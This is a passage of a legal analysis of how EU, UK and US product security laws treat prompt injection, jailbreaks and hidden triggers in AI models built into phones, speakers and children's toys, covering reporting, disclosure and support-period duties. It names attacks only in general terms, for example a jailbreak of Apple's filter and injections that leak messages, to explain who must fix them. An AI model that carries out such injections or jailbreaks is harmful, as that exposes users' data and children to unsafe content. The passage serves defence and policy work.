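| Who has duties under the Act | Phone maker | Speaker maker | Toymaker, but not the provider for this service |
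| Injection that leaks data or triggers an action | Vulnerability | Vulnerability | Vulnerability of the toy |
| Jailbreak that only produces forbidden text | Probably not a vulnerability | Probably not | Probably not |
| Main uncertainty | Whether a model's weights are "software" | Whether a change on the server is a "security update" | Whether the toymaker must report flaws to the provider |

The Cyber Resilience Act lists operating systems, smart-home assistants and internet-connected toys with interactive features as "important" products, which face a stricter check before sale. Technical standards would make that check easier, but as of July 2026 the EU had not formally recognised any for this purpose, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The Commission has said it may issue further guidance on how the Act and the AI Act interact. Until it does, how the Cyber Resilience Act applies to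 AI models has to be worked out by analogy with support chats and storage services.

### Checking suppliers and telling them about flaws

From December 2027, makers must exercise due diligence when they use other companies' components in their products. The European Commission's draft suggests makers ask cloud suppliers for security certificates and write guarantees about vulnerability handling into contracts. It also encourages them to make sure suppliers tell them about changes. A toymaker that learned of a new model version in advance could rerun its tests before children used that version.

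A maker that identifies a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and must deal with it in its own product. This makes the custom of forwarding reports upstream a legal duty. The duty should help when a phone maker finds a hidden trigger in a model file, because the supplier can replace the file for all its customers.

The duty is much weaker for prompt injection than it looks. It covers flaws in the component itself, not those that arise from combining it with the maker's own code. If, as NVIDIA says, the fault usually lies in the application, a travel app's developer would have nothing to forward. Addleshaw Goddard adds that under the final guidance, a maker needn't report a vulnerability if it can confirm that the supplier already knows about it. Suppliers know that their models are vulnerable to prompt injection. The sensible reading is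 that the exemption applies only if the supplier also knows about the particular attack, but the guidance wasn't written with models in mind.

The toymaker's duty is even less clear. The draft requires something similar to due diligence on outside cloud services, but it doesn't clearly require toymakers to report flaws to those services. A toymaker should still tell its provider about a serious prompt injection flaw, because otherwise the provider may never find out and other toys that call the same model will stay exposed.

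### Disclosure policies and published fixes

Every manufacturer will need to have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, and provide a contact address for vulnerability reports. It must also give customers a single point of contact that doesn't rely only on chatbots or other automated tools. These rules should help most with the small device makers that now have no reporting channel. They don't require a bounty, set a deadline for replying to a researcher, or make a company accept jailbreaks that fall outside the definition of a vulnerability.

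Once a security update is available, the maker must publish a description of the flaw, the products affected, its impact and severity, and what users should do. It may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing earlier would be too risky. Under this rule, Apple would have had difficulty leaving RSAC's attack out of its notes for iOS 26.4 if the attack counted as a vulnerability. Apple could have argued that it didn't, because RSAC's forbidden text didn't by itself expose any data.

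It is unclear whether the same rule covers Google's improvement to a classifier on its own servers. A product can include the servers behind it, which suggests that changing them updates the product. But the Act describes security updates as distributed by makers and installed by users. If a server-side change isn't a security update, Google can still fix an unexploited injection quietly in December 2027, as it can today.

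Makers must also provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Under this rule, Apple might have had to ship a new filter against RSAC's attack separately from the rest of iOS 26.4. Security fixes are harder to separate when a model is retrained, because the same file may both resist attacks better and produce better summaries.

Regular security testing also becomes compulsory, and makers have to review whether new threats require new tests, as Orrick reports. For a language model, this should mean adding each newly reported prompt injection to the test set and trying variations on it.

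### The support period

The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, considering what they can reasonably expect. It must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter, and may need to be longer for a phone or an operating system. A toymaker might argue for a shorter period because a child outgrows a talking bear in three years, but that argument is weaker if younger siblings then use the toy. The maker must tell buyers at the time of purchase the month and year when support ends.

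For hardware, the period presumably runs separately for each unit, because the maker places each one on the market at a different time. A promise of five years from a speaker's launch would then be too short for units that reach the market later. The duty also extends to components, so a phone maker can't keep repairing the image decoder while leaving known vulnerabilities in the AI model. But the maker doesn't have to supply the newest AI model, as long as it handles the old one's vulnerabilities effectively.

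Cloud models create a different problem, because providers retire them. If a provider withdraws a toy's model after two years, the toymaker must still support the toy for at least another year, even on the shorter estimate, and has to find another model or another way to keep the toy secure. The Act offers little protection when a company fails, as the maker of the Moxie robot did. A manufacturer that is about to close must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers, but nobody has to take over its servers.

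Replacing a model could also lead the law to treat the product as new. This happens after a "substantial modification", a change that affects the product's intended purpose or its compliance with the security requirements. Under the draft, a major change by an outside cloud provider doesn't count, since the manufacturer doesn't control it. A toymaker's own decision to switch providers might count if it changes where children's conversations go, because the final guidance gives materially altered data flows as an example. According to Orrick, if a product was already on the market before December 2027, the maker doesn't have to bring the whole product into compliance, even after a substantial modification.

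### The UK's product security rules

Since 29 April 2024, the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices. Makers must also publish a contact for reports of security issues, tell people when to expect an acknowledgement and progress updates, and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Makers can extend that period but not shorten it. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

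The rules cover phones, speakers and connected toys. They exclude most laptops and desktop computers, as well as apps that developers sell separately, so they usually don't apply to an injection flaw in a third-party app.

For devices within scope, the rules mainly require makers to provide information. A maker can choose a short update period as long as it states how long the period is, and it doesn't have to fix a particular flaw within a set time. It also doesn't have to notify the government of an attack, forward a report to a model provider or publish what it has fixed. The rules don't mention AI models. Someone who finds that a speaker leaks messages should at least be able to find out where to report it, but a parent whose child's toy talks about sex may get no help from the same contact, because the maker can reply that what the toy says isn't a security issue.

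### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers the provider in the toy example, which the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them, and keep that documentation up to date. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of free, openly licensed models are mostly exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to be classified as having "systemic risk".

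This documentation should help a toymaker judge whether a model is suitable for children. The law requires it to cover matters such as acceptable uses, technical requirements and the kinds of input the model takes, but not newly discovered flaws. A provider that learned of a new injection attack could probably comply without telling its customers within a week.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves harm such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A large leak of private messages might qualify on the last ground. A reliable prompt injection that nobody has used wouldn't qualify, since it hasn't caused any harm. The law doesn't require the provider to send the report to device makers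 that use the model.

### United States

No general federal law in the US requires makers of consumer devices to accept vulnerability reports, supply updates for a minimum period or report an exploited flaw in a model. The Federal Communications Commission created a voluntary security label for connected devices in 2024.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 2013 case, it alleged that the phone maker HTC had added insecure software to its phones and had no process for handling vulnerability reports from outsiders. HTC settled and agreed to release patches. The same reasoning could apply to a device maker that ignored repeated reports of a prompt injection that exposed messages, or that advertised its assistant as secure when it knew otherwise. No published FTC case appears to have tested this reasoning on a prompt injection or a jailbreak.

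A maker that promises no updates is harder to accuse of deception. FTC staff looked at 184 connected products in 2024 and found that nearly 89% of the makers' product pages didn't state how long software support would last. The UK's rules require makers to state this.

Children's products face more rules. Companies need parental consent to collect personal data from children under 13. In 2025 the FTC enforced this rule against Apitor, a maker of programmable robot toys, because third-party code in its app collected children's locations without that consent. A toymaker is therefore unlikely to avoid responsibility for children's data by blaming its model provider. But the case was about consent, and the FTC did not allege that Apitor had mishandled a flaw in an AI model.

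Makers of consumer products must also tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission promptly if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. An overheating battery plainly qualifies. It is less clear whether an AI toy bear that explains how to light a match has a defect, because the danger comes from what the child does with the answer. A toymaker that receives a report of such an answer would be wise to consult a lawyer before handling it as a customer support issue.

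California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020, but that law doesn't set an update period or a reporting process. The state's newer law on the most advanced AI models requires the models' developers, but not the phone makers or toymakers that use them, to report certain critical safety incidents. The temporary bans on AI toys in California and New York restrict sales but don't set up a process for reporting and fixing flaws in toys that children already own.
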